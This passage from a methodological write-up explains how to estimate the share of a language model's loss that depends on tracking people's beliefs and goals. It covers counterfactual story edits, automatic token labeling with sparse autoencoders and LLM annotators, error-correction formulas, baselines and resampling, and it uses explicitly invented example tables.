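In text, one phrase often serves several purposes. "While she was away" sets up the grammar of the sentence, makes travel a likely topic and indicates what Clara missed, so deleting it changes all three. An analyst also can't remove syntax and leave a normal passage with the same topic and beliefs. They could scramble the words, but the model would then predict badly partly because its training data contained little scrambled text. Training a separate language model that learns everything except how to track beliefs would be closer to the maze experiment, but that would require removing all useful evidence of beliefs from its training text without changing anything else.

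The method used to remove a cause matters even when the cause is a whole sentence. Goodall and colleagues compared deleting a premise with keeping it in the text but blocking the model's access to it, and found that the two were not interchangeable. They also warn that a shared topic or a speaker's background can make one piece of text predict another even when neither directly influences the other.

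### Reporting a range

Editing only the evidence for Clara's belief measures last-in credit. This is the easiest figure to get, but it leaves out everything the model could have predicted from another cause as well as from her belief. To get first-in credit too, an analyst needs passages with the other cause removed.

This is practical for some pairs of causes. Suppose the story mentions that Clara's family always keeps letters in the drawer. The analyst can write versions of the story for each combination, with or without that sentence and with or without evidence that she missed the move. The versions without evidence of her belief use averaged probabilities, as in the earlier removal test. The figures below are invented.

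| Information available | Probability of "drawer" | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Family habit only | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Clara's belief only | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The total improvement is 1.79 nats. Clara's belief gets 1.39 nats if it comes first and 0.69 if it comes last, so the analyst should report a share of 39 to 77 percent, with an average of 58 percent. Grammar is present in all four versions, so neither the total nor the share measures its contribution.

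A mental share is best calculated with all the removable nonmental causes in one group. The average is then always the midpoint of the range, and it doesn't change if someone later splits "topic" into two categories. With three or more separate causes, a cause added in the middle can get more or less credit than it would if added either first or last, so the first-in to last-in range may not cover every order.

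The range for a set of tokens can also be misleadingly narrow. In the two stories about the boxes, the belief's first-in credit is 0.69 nats on one token and zero on the other, and its last-in credit is the reverse. Over both tokens, the belief gets half the improvement under either rule, even though its share of each token could be anything from zero to 100 percent. An analyst should also report the average absolute gap between first-in and last-in credit on individual tokens, which here is 0.69 nats.

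## Labeling a whole corpus automatically and correcting for errors

Annotators and story edits can cover a few thousand tokens, but a training corpus has billions or trillions. To label all of it, an analyst can train a small classifier on a labeled sample, run it on the rest, and use human labels to correct for its mistakes. The correction matters most when the label is rare, because even a low false-positive rate can then produce more false positives than true positives.

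### A pipeline for medical tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a sparse autoencoder to label medical tokens so that they could leave those tokens out of a language model's training. At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers. A single number usually responds to several unrelated concepts, because the model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers (*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, 2026). A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the list into a much longer one in which most entries are zero. Each entry, called a feature, ideally responds to one concept.

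The pipeline has four steps:

1. Rathi and Radford took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another decided from the description whether the feature was medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600.
2. They labeled a token medical if at least two of these features were at least 4 standard deviations above their average activity. They required two because a single feature might also respond to related subjects such as biochemistry.
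3. They extended the label to any neighboring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This way, the label can cover "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
4. They trained a classifier on 8.2 million of these tokens, half of them medical. It combines the internal states of two small language models, one that predicts text from left to right and one that predicts it from right to left.

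The last step saves money, since running Gemma and the autoencoder on a whole corpus would be too expensive.

The classifier had an F1 score of 0.856 on validation data and 0.894 on test data. F1 combines precision, the fraction of marked tokens that have the label, with recall, the fraction of tokens with the label that the classifier marks. It is 1 if both are perfect and low if either is low. But both F1 scores measure agreement with the pipeline's labels, which Rathi and Radford describe as systematically noisy. If the features consistently miss some medical phrase, a classifier that also misses it gets a higher score than one that catches it.

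F1 also depends on how common the label is. Suppose a classifier marks 85 percent of the tokens that have a label and 5 percent of those that don't. Its F1 is 0.89 if half the tokens have the label, but 0.49 if only 3 percent do, because then about two-thirds of the tokens it marks don't have the label. Mind dependence may be similarly rare, so a high F1 on evenly split data is weak evidence that a classifier will have a high F1 on the whole corpus.

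### What would change for minds

Features described as being about beliefs or emotions would probably mark words that mention them, such as "believed", and miss "drawer". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found a similar problem with features that seemed to track reasoning. They selected features that were much more active on text containing reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the words associated with each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Further tests found counterexamples for the rest, so no feature met their criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

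They suggest that the autoencoder's bias toward short descriptions is part of the cause. One feature can represent a recurring word like "wait", but reasoning varies so much that representing it would take many. The same could easily be true of "thinks" and belief tracking. An analyst can test a feature by inserting "thinks" into a recipe and by rewriting a false-belief story without mental verbs. A useful feature should stay inactive in the recipe and active in the story.

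The choice of layer can help distinguish emotional wording from emotion implied by the situation. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a pattern for each of 171 emotions by averaging Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity over stories about that emotion. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol, feeling great and wanting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made little systematic difference in early layers but raised the "terrified" pattern in later ones. Only one digit changed, so this pattern wasn't just responding to emotional words. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers represent the emotional content of words, while later layers represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming text.

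To find out what contributed to a prediction, an analyst should also use the model's internal state from one token before the predicted token. A language model predicts "drawer" from its state at the previous word, and by the time it computes its state at "drawer", it has already received that word as input. Rathi and Radford could use the state at the token itself because they wanted to know what the token was about.

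Spreading labels to neighboring tokens would also introduce errors. In "opened the drawer", it could give "the" a mental label, although grammar is enough to predict it. Giving every token in a sentence or document the same label has the same problem. Rathi and Radford found that classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse for medicine, but medical words tend to occur together. A sentence that depends on Clara's belief may contain only one mind-dependent token.

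Rathi and Radford distinguish between text that contains medical knowledge and text that improves a model's medical capabilities. Their classifier looks for the first kind as a proxy for the second, and they note that some influential tokens may contain no medical knowledge. They tested this proxy by training models on the filtered text. On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. This shows that the labels work for filtering, but individual labels could still be wrong. Even a perfect list of the tokens that teach a model to track beliefs would not identify which tokens require belief tracking to predict. For example, the sentence "Clara didn't know that the letter had moved" might teach a model a lot about beliefs even though its words are mostly predictable.

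The classifier also uses text on both sides of a token, which helps with a word like "virus" because a later sentence may show whether the subject is medicine or computers. But suppose nothing before "drawer" indicates that Clara missed the move, and the next sentence is "Nobody had told her about the safe." The classifier could then label "drawer" mind-dependent because of a sentence that was not available to the language model when it predicted the word. For loss attribution, an analyst should train a classifier on the preceding text only, even if it scores lower.

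### Language models as annotators

An analyst could skip the autoencoder and have a large language model apply the annotators' codebook. Like a human annotator, the model should see only the preceding text and guess each word before labeling it. The analyst could then train the small classifier on a few thousand of the model's labels.

The prompt can greatly change the results. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models mark errors in short texts such as weather reports, and compared the models' marks with their own on 84 texts. The basic prompt included the human annotators' guidelines and required a reason for each mark.

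| Prompt | F1, Llama 3.3 | F1, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Without detailed guidelines | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Without reasons | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| With five examples | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| With a request to reason first | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Detailed guidelines helped both models, but examples helped one and hurt the other. When Llama had to reason first, its reasoning often led it to leave real errors unmarked. An analyst therefore has to test prompts with the model they plan to use, against human labels for the same task, and keep those labels separate from the ones used to correct errors later.

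How well language models agree with people depends heavily on the task. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people sorted 1,150 web documents by subject, type and level, and each agreed more with two language models than with the other people. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports agreement of 0.794 between DeepSeek-R1 and people on story structure, compared with 0.872 between people. But the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) finds that correlations between models and people on narrative labels are typically low to moderate. Marking exact words is harder still. For translation errors, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.45 between human annotators and about 0.30 between models and humans.

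Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025) ran the most relevant test in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*. They used six recorded dialogues, with 1,142 utterances, in which one person searches a building while another gives directions from an incomplete map. Three language models recorded each speaker's beliefs, goals and commitments after every utterance, using only the transcript. Two people did the same, first from the transcript and then with video. The models did well on simple cases but made systematic errors when they had to reason about space or interpret hesitant, broken speech.

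One kind of error in Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's scheme is an unsupported belief, which sounds plausible but has no basis in the dialogue. For example, an annotator might record that the searcher now wants to follow directions when nothing has changed. A model that makes this error while labeling tokens would label too many ordinary words as depending on someone's goals. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also separate mistakes in inference from cases where the transcript lacks information that is in the video. Missing information shouldn't count against a token labeler, because the predicting model also has only the text.

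### Errors that models share

Using several models and taking a vote helps less than we might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. For n judges with an average correlation of r, a standard approximation is

equivalent number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

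With ten judges this gives 3.5, which matches their figure. Even with unlimited judges, it would stay below five. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports stronger correlations between models that are individually accurate and between models with the same developer or design. Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models built specifically to make decisions and finds that the two kinds agree with each other more than with human labels.

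The annotator may also share errors with the model whose loss the analyst is attributing. Suppose Clara can see through a glass door that someone is opening the safe, but neither model infers this. When she goes straight to the safe, the predicting model has a high loss on the word "safe", and the annotator leaves the word unlabeled because it fails to connect it to her belief. Missing labels would then be concentrated on high-loss tokens, where they most distort the share of loss attributed to modeling a mind. Using an annotator from another developer may reduce the shared errors, but only human labels can show how many remain.

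### Correcting the count of a rare label

The standard correction uses two error rates. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the fraction of tokens without the label that the classifier leaves unmarked. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from the fraction of tokens that a classifier should mark:

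marked = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true fraction gives

true = (marked + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that 3 percent of tokens depend on modeling a mind, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. It correctly marks 0.85 × 3 = 2.55 percent of all tokens and wrongly marks 0.05 × 97 = 4.85 percent. In total it marks 7.4 percent, about two and a half times the true share. The formula recovers the true share: (0.074 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.024 / 0.80 = 0.03.

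The correction works only if the analyst knows the error rates precisely, especially specificity. If specificity is estimated at 94 percent instead of 95, the corrected figure is 1.8 percent, and at 96 it is 4.2 percent. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 human-labeled tokens that don't depend on modeling a mind. Errors in the sensitivity estimate matter less here, since using 80 percent instead of 85 would give 3.2 percent.

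*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is also less stable when the classifier is poor, because the denominator is then small. With a sensitivity of 40 percent, underestimating specificity by one point would reduce the corrected figure from 3 percent to 0.1 percent.

Published uses of the formula show the same weakness. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalog was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to estimate how often reviewers of the same scientific paper make similar points. The model's sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity was 91 out of 94. Three errors in 94 are consistent with a false-alarm rate from about 1 to 9 percent. To account for this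 uncertainty, the study recalculates its results 10,000 times with a new draw of papers and error rates each time. An analyst can do the same, drawing documents instead of papers.

For even rarer labels, the formula may be useless on the whole corpus. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, notes that when only about one report in a thousand is a true case, almost any false-alarm rate will produce more false alarms than true cases. It therefore applies the correction only to reports that a first filter selects, where true cases are much more common. A similar filter could select passages where people act or speak, but the analyst would still need a random sample of the remaining text to estimate what the filter missed.

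The formula also assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same across the corpus. A classifier that performs well on novels may wrongly mark many variable names in code, so the analyst should estimate error rates separately for each main type of text.

### Weighting errors by loss

Even when the count of mind-dependent tokens is correct, their share of the loss can still be wrong, because the tokens that the classifier mislabels may have unusually high or low loss. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes the general point that annotation errors bias a later analysis if they are related to the other variables in it. The table below uses invented losses for 10,000 tokens and the same classifier error rates as before. The mind-dependent tokens that the classifier misses are also hard for the predicting model, and many of its false alarms are in stock phrases like "I think".

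| Tokens | Number | Average loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind-dependent, marked | 255 | 2.47 | 630 |
| Mind-dependent, missed | 45 | 6.00 | 270 |
| Other, wrongly marked | 485 | 1.00 | 485 |
| Other, unmarked | 9,215 | 2.05 | 18,915 |
| **All** | **10,000** | **2.03** | **20,300** |

Mind-dependent tokens account for 900 of the 20,300 nats of loss, or 4.4 percent. Marked tokens account for 1,115 nats, or 5.5 percent. Putting 5.5 percent into the formula with the ordinary error rates gives 0.6 percent, which is much further from the true 4.4 percent than the uncorrected figure.

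The formula works if you calculate every rate in nats instead of tokens. The classifier marks 630 of the 900 nats on mind-dependent tokens, so its weighted sensitivity is 70 percent. It leaves 18,915 of the 19,400 nats on other tokens unmarked, so its weighted specificity is 97.5 percent. The corrected share is (0.055 + 0.975 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.975 − 1), or about 4.4 percent.

The analyst can reuse the human labels for another predicting model but has to recalculate the weighted rates because the losses will differ.

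### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to get valid confidence intervals from machine predictions without assuming anything about how accurate the predictions are. For an average, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) sets out, the estimate has two parts:

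estimate = average machine value over the corpus + average of (human value − machine value) over the human sample

When estimating a share of loss, a token's value is its loss if it has the label and zero if it doesn't. In the invented corpus, the machine values average 1,115 / 10,000, or 0.1115 nats per token. Suppose people label a random sample of 2,000 tokens, where the human values average 0.093 nats and the machine values average 0.114. The machine average is then 0.021 too high, so the corrected estimate for the corpus is 0.1115 − 0.021 = 0.0905 nats per token. Dividing by the average loss of 2.03 gives a share of 4.5 percent, close to the true 4.4.

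The machine labels reduce the uncertainty because the sample is now needed only to estimate the difference between human and machine values, which usually varies less than the human values do. How much this helps depends on the sample. The table gives approximate 95 percent margins of error for 2,000 human labels in the invented corpus, assuming that tokens are independent and that all tokens in a row of the previous table have the same loss.

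| How the analyst chooses tokens for people to label | Human labels only | With machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every token equally likely | ±1.2 points | ±1.0 points |
| In proportion to loss | ±0.9 points | ±0.8 points |

Here, sampling in proportion to loss helps more than adding billions of machine labels. With uniform sampling, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from high-loss tokens that the classifier missed, and the sample would include only about nine of them. When tokens have unequal chances of selection, the analyst has to weight their labels accordingly. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a related method that mainly requires these chances to be known and not too close to zero. If a token has no chance of selection, the correction can't detect an error in its machine label.

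Bad machine labels can make the result less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, λ, on the machine values. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula for an average:

estimate = λ × average machine value over the corpus + average of (human value − λ × machine value) over the human sample

This is the original method when λ is 1, and it ignores the machine labels when λ is 0. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the best λ is the one that minimizes the variance. For uniform sampling in the invented corpus, the best λ is about 0.76.

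Instead of collecting human labels, the analyst could measure the gain in nats from removing the evidence for a belief, with matched controls. A classifier that needs little compute could predict that gain for every token. The analyst would then run the full test on a random sample and use the same formula to estimate the average gain over the corpus. This suits the evidence definition better than yes-or-no labels because it counts only the part of each token's loss that the belief affects. However, a random sample consists mostly of words like "of" and "the", which may have no obvious belief to edit, so people would have to decide when to record a gain of zero without running a test.

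Prediction-powered inference corrects machine values only toward the values in the sample. In the earlier example with two annotators, the share was 2 percent if both had to mark a token and 8 percent if one mark was enough. With enough labels, the method would give a narrow interval around the figure for whichever rule the analyst chose.

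## Computing the share and showing how far it depends on the choices

With corrected labels and measured gains in nats, an analyst can compute a share of loss in at least four ways. Each measures something different, and for the same model and text one result can be several times another.

### Four shares and their formulas

For token i, let b_i be the baseline predictor's loss, m_i the model's loss, and r_i the model's loss after the analyst removes the evidence about minds. M is the set of tokens with a mental label.

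share of tokens = number of tokens in M / number of all tokens

share of remaining loss = sum of m_i over M / sum of m_i over all tokens

share of improvement = sum of (b_i − m_i) over M / sum of (b_i − m_i) over all tokens

removal share = sum of (r_i − m_i) over all tokens / sum of (b_i − m_i) over all tokens

The share of tokens shows how common mind-dependent tokens are. It depends on the tokenizer, because a word split in two counts twice. The share of remaining loss shows how much of the model's current error falls on these tokens, including error that no predictor could avoid. The share of improvement shows how much of the model's advantage over the baseline falls on these tokens.

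All three shares include each labeled token in full, so they count the effects of grammar and repetition on predicting "drawer" as effects of Clara's belief. The removal share counts only the increase in loss when the evidence about minds is removed. It comes closest to testing the claim that lowering the loss requires modeling people.

### A corpus of 1,000 tokens

The figures below are invented. Losses are in nats per token, except in the last row.

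| Tokens | Number | Baseline loss | Model loss | Loss added by removing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmental | 700 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 250 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Mainly mental | 50 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **4,650** | **2,500** | **175** |

The model improves on the baseline by 4,650 − 2,500, or 2,150 nats. For the first three shares, the analyst must also decide whether mixed tokens belong in M.

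| Share | Mainly mental tokens only | Mixed tokens too |
|---|---|---|
| Of tokens | 50 / 1,000 = 5% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Of remaining loss | 200 / 2,500 = 8% | 1,100 / 2,500 = 44% |
| Of improvement | 150 / 2,150 = 7% | 750 / 2,150 = 35% |
| Removal share | | 175 / 2,150 = 8.1% |

The share ranges from 5 to 44 percent, depending on the choices made. Someone who wanted to show that modeling minds matters a lot could report 44 percent, and a skeptic could report 5 percent, without either making an arithmetic error.

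The improvement on mixed and mainly mental tokens together is 750 nats, but removing the evidence about minds reverses only 175 of them. The removal reverses half of the improvement on mainly mental tokens and a sixth of it on mixed tokens. The removal share is last-in credit, which counts only what this evidence adds when all the other causes are already present, so it excludes any overlap with them.

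It also leaves out what a better model might gain, since some of the remaining 2,500 nats may come from beliefs that this model fails to track. The refitted scaling curves discussed earlier put Chinchilla's reducible loss at roughly 0.2 nats per token, which would be 200 nats here. The removal share for a perfect predictor would be 7 percent (175 / 2,350) if none of that loss depended on minds, and 16 percent (375 / 2,350) if all of it did.

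### A published removal share

Researchers have computed a similar fraction for other kinds of information. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, wanted to know why longer contexts help. They gave models 512 extra tokens of earlier Wikipedia text, altered that text in various ways, and computed

share removed = (loss with altered text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the extra text − loss with intact text)

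This fraction is easy to interpret because its numerator and denominator concern the same piece of text. It is near 0 if the alteration destroys nothing useful and near 1 if the altered text is no more useful than no text at all.

| Alteration of the extra text | Gain removed, next 256 tokens | Gain removed, following 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Replace with older text from the same document | 55% | 69% |
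| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |

Shuffling words within groups of three can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", yet shuffling the nearer tokens of the extra text removed only 14 percent of the gain from them. Most of that gain did not depend on who did what to whom, which a reader needs to know to work out what anyone believes. The models used GPT-2's design, so the result may not hold for current ones.

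O'Connor and Andreas trained a new model for each change to the text. An earlier study had changed the text only during testing, which mixes the effect of losing information with the effect of giving a model text unlike anything it has seen. Retraining is impractical for evidence about minds, so matched control edits have to be used instead.

Their results also show why a share should be reported with an amount in nats. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4 percent, or 0.04 nats per token, so even a large share of that gain is a very small part of the loss.

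### Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines the denominator of both the share of improvement and the removal share. The next table uses the same model and corpus but a stronger baseline, whose losses, invented for this example, are 2.8 nats on nonmental tokens, 5.0 on mixed tokens and 6.5 on mainly mental tokens.

| Baseline | Improvement (nats) | Share of improvement, mainly mental only | Share of improvement, mixed too | Removal share |
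|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess (11.5 nats per token) | 9,000 | 4% | 26% | 1.9% |
| Original baseline | 2,150 | 7% | 35% | 8.1% |
| Stronger baseline | 1,035 | 12% | 46% | 16.9% |

Removing the evidence adds 175 nats in every row, but the removal share is nine times as large in the bottom row as in the top. A stronger baseline already predicts much of the grammar and many stock phrases, so a larger part of what is left for the model to improve involves minds.

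A baseline can also use some of the evidence that the analyst removes. For example, a predictor limited to the last four words can use "thinks" if it is among them. The analyst should therefore run the baseline on the edited passages too. If removing the evidence raises the original baseline's loss by 20 nats, only 155 of the 175 nats are part of the model's advantage, and the removal share is 7.2 percent. This correction is essential when the baseline is a good language model. If the baseline were last year's model, with a total loss of 2,600 nats on this corpus, the improvement would be 100 nats and the uncorrected removal share would be 175 percent.

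### How much short word sequences predict

A natural baseline is a predictor that uses only which words tend to follow which, since nobody would say that it models a mind. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) measured how well such statistics predict text when the corpus is very large. They counted sequences in 360 billion tokens of The Pile, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text, and treated a token as predicted if the counts gave it a probability above one half.

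A 5-gram predictor, which uses the four preceding tokens, predicted 29 percent of the tokens in human-written text. An unbounded version, which uses the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the corpus, predicted 47 percent. The median run was six tokens long. The unbounded version was good at completing common phrases, names, and words that the tokenizer had split, such as "hippopotamus", but poor at recalling facts.

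*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* gets the 68 to 79 percent match mentioned earlier by picking, for each token, the best of up to 378 rules after seeing the model's prediction. A single rule fixed in advance matches the model less often, on 57 percent of tokens in simple stories and 44 percent in Wikipedia. These figures measure agreement with the model, whose own top choice is correct for about 70 percent of tokens in the stories and 55 percent in Wikipedia.

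None of these percentages is a share of loss. If word sequences predict 47 percent of tokens, we can't conclude that modeling minds accounts for at most 53 percent of the loss, because the remaining tokens carry most of the loss and may be hard to predict for many reasons.

The unbounded predictor has an infinite loss. For more than half of all tokens, Liu and colleagues found only one continuation in the corpus, to which the predictor gives a probability of 1. That continuation was wrong about a quarter of the time. The predictor therefore gave at least one token in eight a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. To use these counts as a baseline, an analyst has to mix them with something that gives every token some probability, such as overall token frequencies, and the result depends on how they are mixed.

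In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of predicting a token in children's stories from a fixed number of preceding tokens. Methods with the same context length had different losses, so "a 5-gram baseline" could refer to several numbers. But with contexts of up to about 32 tokens, several kinds of neural language model reached nearly the same loss, which suggests that they were close to the best any predictor could do with that much text.

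A neural model restricted to a short context is therefore a better-defined baseline than a table of counts. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how uncertainty about the next token falls as context grows, and an analyst could report the share for several context lengths in the same way, such as one token, four tokens and the current sentence. The baseline should be trained on contexts of the length being tested. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, a model trained on single-token contexts came much closer to the true two-token statistics than a model trained on full contexts and then given one token. Shortening the context of an ordinary model would make the baseline too weak and overstate the improvement over it.

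Large neural models don't make word counts redundant, either. Liu and colleagues counted token sequences of any length in a corpus of 1.8 trillion tokens and mixed these counts into the predictions of Llama-2 70B. Its test perplexity fell from 4.65 to 3.95. They call this a 19 percent improvement because they measure how much closer perplexity gets to 1. The loss falls by 0.16 nats, or 11 percent. Some of the benefit may come from text that the test documents share with the counted corpus. On Wikipedia articles newer than that corpus, simple mixing improved the 13-billion-parameter model by 0 to 6 percent on the same measure, compared with 23 percent on The Pile.

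In *The COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) supplied counts of sequences of up to six tokens to models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters during training. Validation loss improved as much as it would have with 46 to 89 percent more computation. A model can thus do worse than simple counts on some tokens, which makes its improvement over the counts negative there. The analyst should keep these negative values in the total, since dropping them would inflate the denominator.

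### Resampling documents

Tokens from the same text are not independent, since a story about a misunderstanding may have dozens of words that depend on what somebody wrongly believes, while a repair manual may have almost none. Test questions about a shared passage have the same problem, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that ordinary error bars are then misleading. *GYROval* (2026) cites a standard correction from survey research:

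design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of tokens per document, and ρ is the correlation between tokens in the same document. Suppose an analyst labels 50 tokens from each of 20 documents, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 tokens give about as much precision as 170 independent ones. If 5 percent have the label, the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points instead of 1.4. Taking 5 tokens from each of 200 documents would reduce it to 1.6.

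Resampling is simpler for a ratio such as the removal share. The analyst randomly draws as many documents as the original sample contains, with replacement, then sums the numerator and the denominator over the drawn documents and divides. The analyst repeats this several thousand times and takes the range of the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups for the same reason.

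Suppose the invented corpus consists of ten documents, each with 215 nats of improvement. Removing the evidence adds 60 nats in each of two stories and about 7 nats in each of the other eight documents. The removal share is 8.1 percent, and resampling individual tokens gives an interval of about 7.2 to 9.1 percent. Resampling documents gives a wider interval, 3.2 to 15.6 percent, because about one resample in nine contains neither story and a few contain five or more copies of them.

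Ten documents are too few even for this method. *GYROval* mentions a customary minimum of about 50 groups and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to raise false alarms 5 percent of the time raise them 8 to 12 percent of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes similar failures of the usual formulas when questions come in groups.

The interval also covers only the uncertainty from the choice of documents. Changing the baseline moved the removal share from 1.9 to 16.9 percent on the same documents, a difference that resampling them would not show.

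### A few hard tokens

A few labels can determine a share because tokens contribute so unequally to the loss. The example about Melquíades from Helm and colleagues contains the phrase "inspired by the prints in one of Melquíades' books". Four of its 13 tokens, "inspired", "prints", "one" and the start of the name, account for 91 percent of the phrase's remaining loss. "Inspired" alone accounts for 32 percent. If one annotator considers it evidence of a character's goal and another doesn't, their shares for the phrase will differ by 32 percentage points.

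Discarding hard tokens as outliers would change the quantity being measured, because they are part of the average that training lowers. It is better for at least two people to label each of the hardest 1 percent of tokens, and to report how much of the numerator comes from those tokens. The removal share is less sensitive to disputed labels, but it can also depend on a small number of tokens. In the invented corpus, 5 percent of the tokens account for 43 percent of the 175 nats.

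### Fiction, dialogue, code and reference text

A share for one kind of text says little about another. The invented figures below show how the mixture affects the total.

| Text | Improvement (nats per token) | Loss added by removal (nats per token) | Removal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 2.0 | 0.30 | 15% |
| Dialogue | 1.8 | 0.36 | 20% |
| Reference | 2.4 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Code | 2.5 | 0.025 | 1% |

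A corpus with 10 percent fiction, 10 percent dialogue, 50 percent reference text and 30 percent code has a removal share of 4 percent. With 40 percent fiction, 30 percent dialogue, 20 percent reference text and 10 percent code, the share is 12 percent. The analyst should add up the nats across the four types of text before dividing, because averaging the four types' removal shares would give 9.5 percent for any mixture.

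The share could differ between kinds of text, partly because of what counts as modeling a mind. Fiction probably has more mistaken people in it than reference text, so tracking beliefs should help more there. Almost every line of dialogue involves goals and norms, but dialogue also has many stock replies that a baseline can predict. In code, the lines after a function name such as "sort_by_date" depend on what the programmer wants the function to do. Code could have one of the highest shares if predicting those lines counts as modeling the programmer's goal, or a share close to zero if the function name counts as a fact about the program.

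Published figures confirm that ordinary loss, and how much word counts can reduce it, vary with the text. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, models with 1.4 billion parameters have a loss of 1.22 nats per token on simple stories and 2.26 on Wikipedia. GPT-4 wrote those stories for children, so they are a poor guide to novels. Liu and colleagues added unbounded counts to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on text from permissively licensed sources. The counts lowered its loss by 0.95 nats per token on business emails, 0.53 on Wikipedia and 0.43 on descriptions of medical research grants. Emails are full of people's requests and intentions, yet the counts helped most there, perhaps because emails contain so many signatures and quoted replies. Repetition may therefore account for much of the predictability of a genre that seems social.

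### What to report with a share

A percentage can't be compared with any other unless its denominator is reported. The list below gives what a reader needs to judge a claimed share, with entries for the invented corpus where available.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The formula, with both amounts in nats | Removal share, 175 / 2,150 = 8.1% |
| Whose minds and which states count | Beliefs and goals of authors and characters, with norms reported separately |
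| What the model lacks in the "without" condition | Evidence of the mental state, with predictions averaged over the possible states and the effect of control edits subtracted |
| How mixed tokens get credit | Only the loss that removal adds, with first-in credit for a subset |
| The baseline's loss, context length and training text, and the share under other baselines | 1.9% with a uniform guess, 16.9% with a stronger baseline |
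| The model, its context length, and results for at least one other model | A false-belief check for each model, so that a zero is interpretable |
| Who or what labeled the tokens, and how well they agreed | The full table of agreement counts, and the share before and after correcting machine labels |
| The mixture of texts, and a share for each kind | Two stories and eight other documents |
| An interval from resampling documents, and how many there were | 3.2 to 15.6%, from ten documents |
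| How much the hardest or most affected tokens contribute | 5% of tokens supply 43% of the added loss |
| The results under the other formulas | 5 to 44% |
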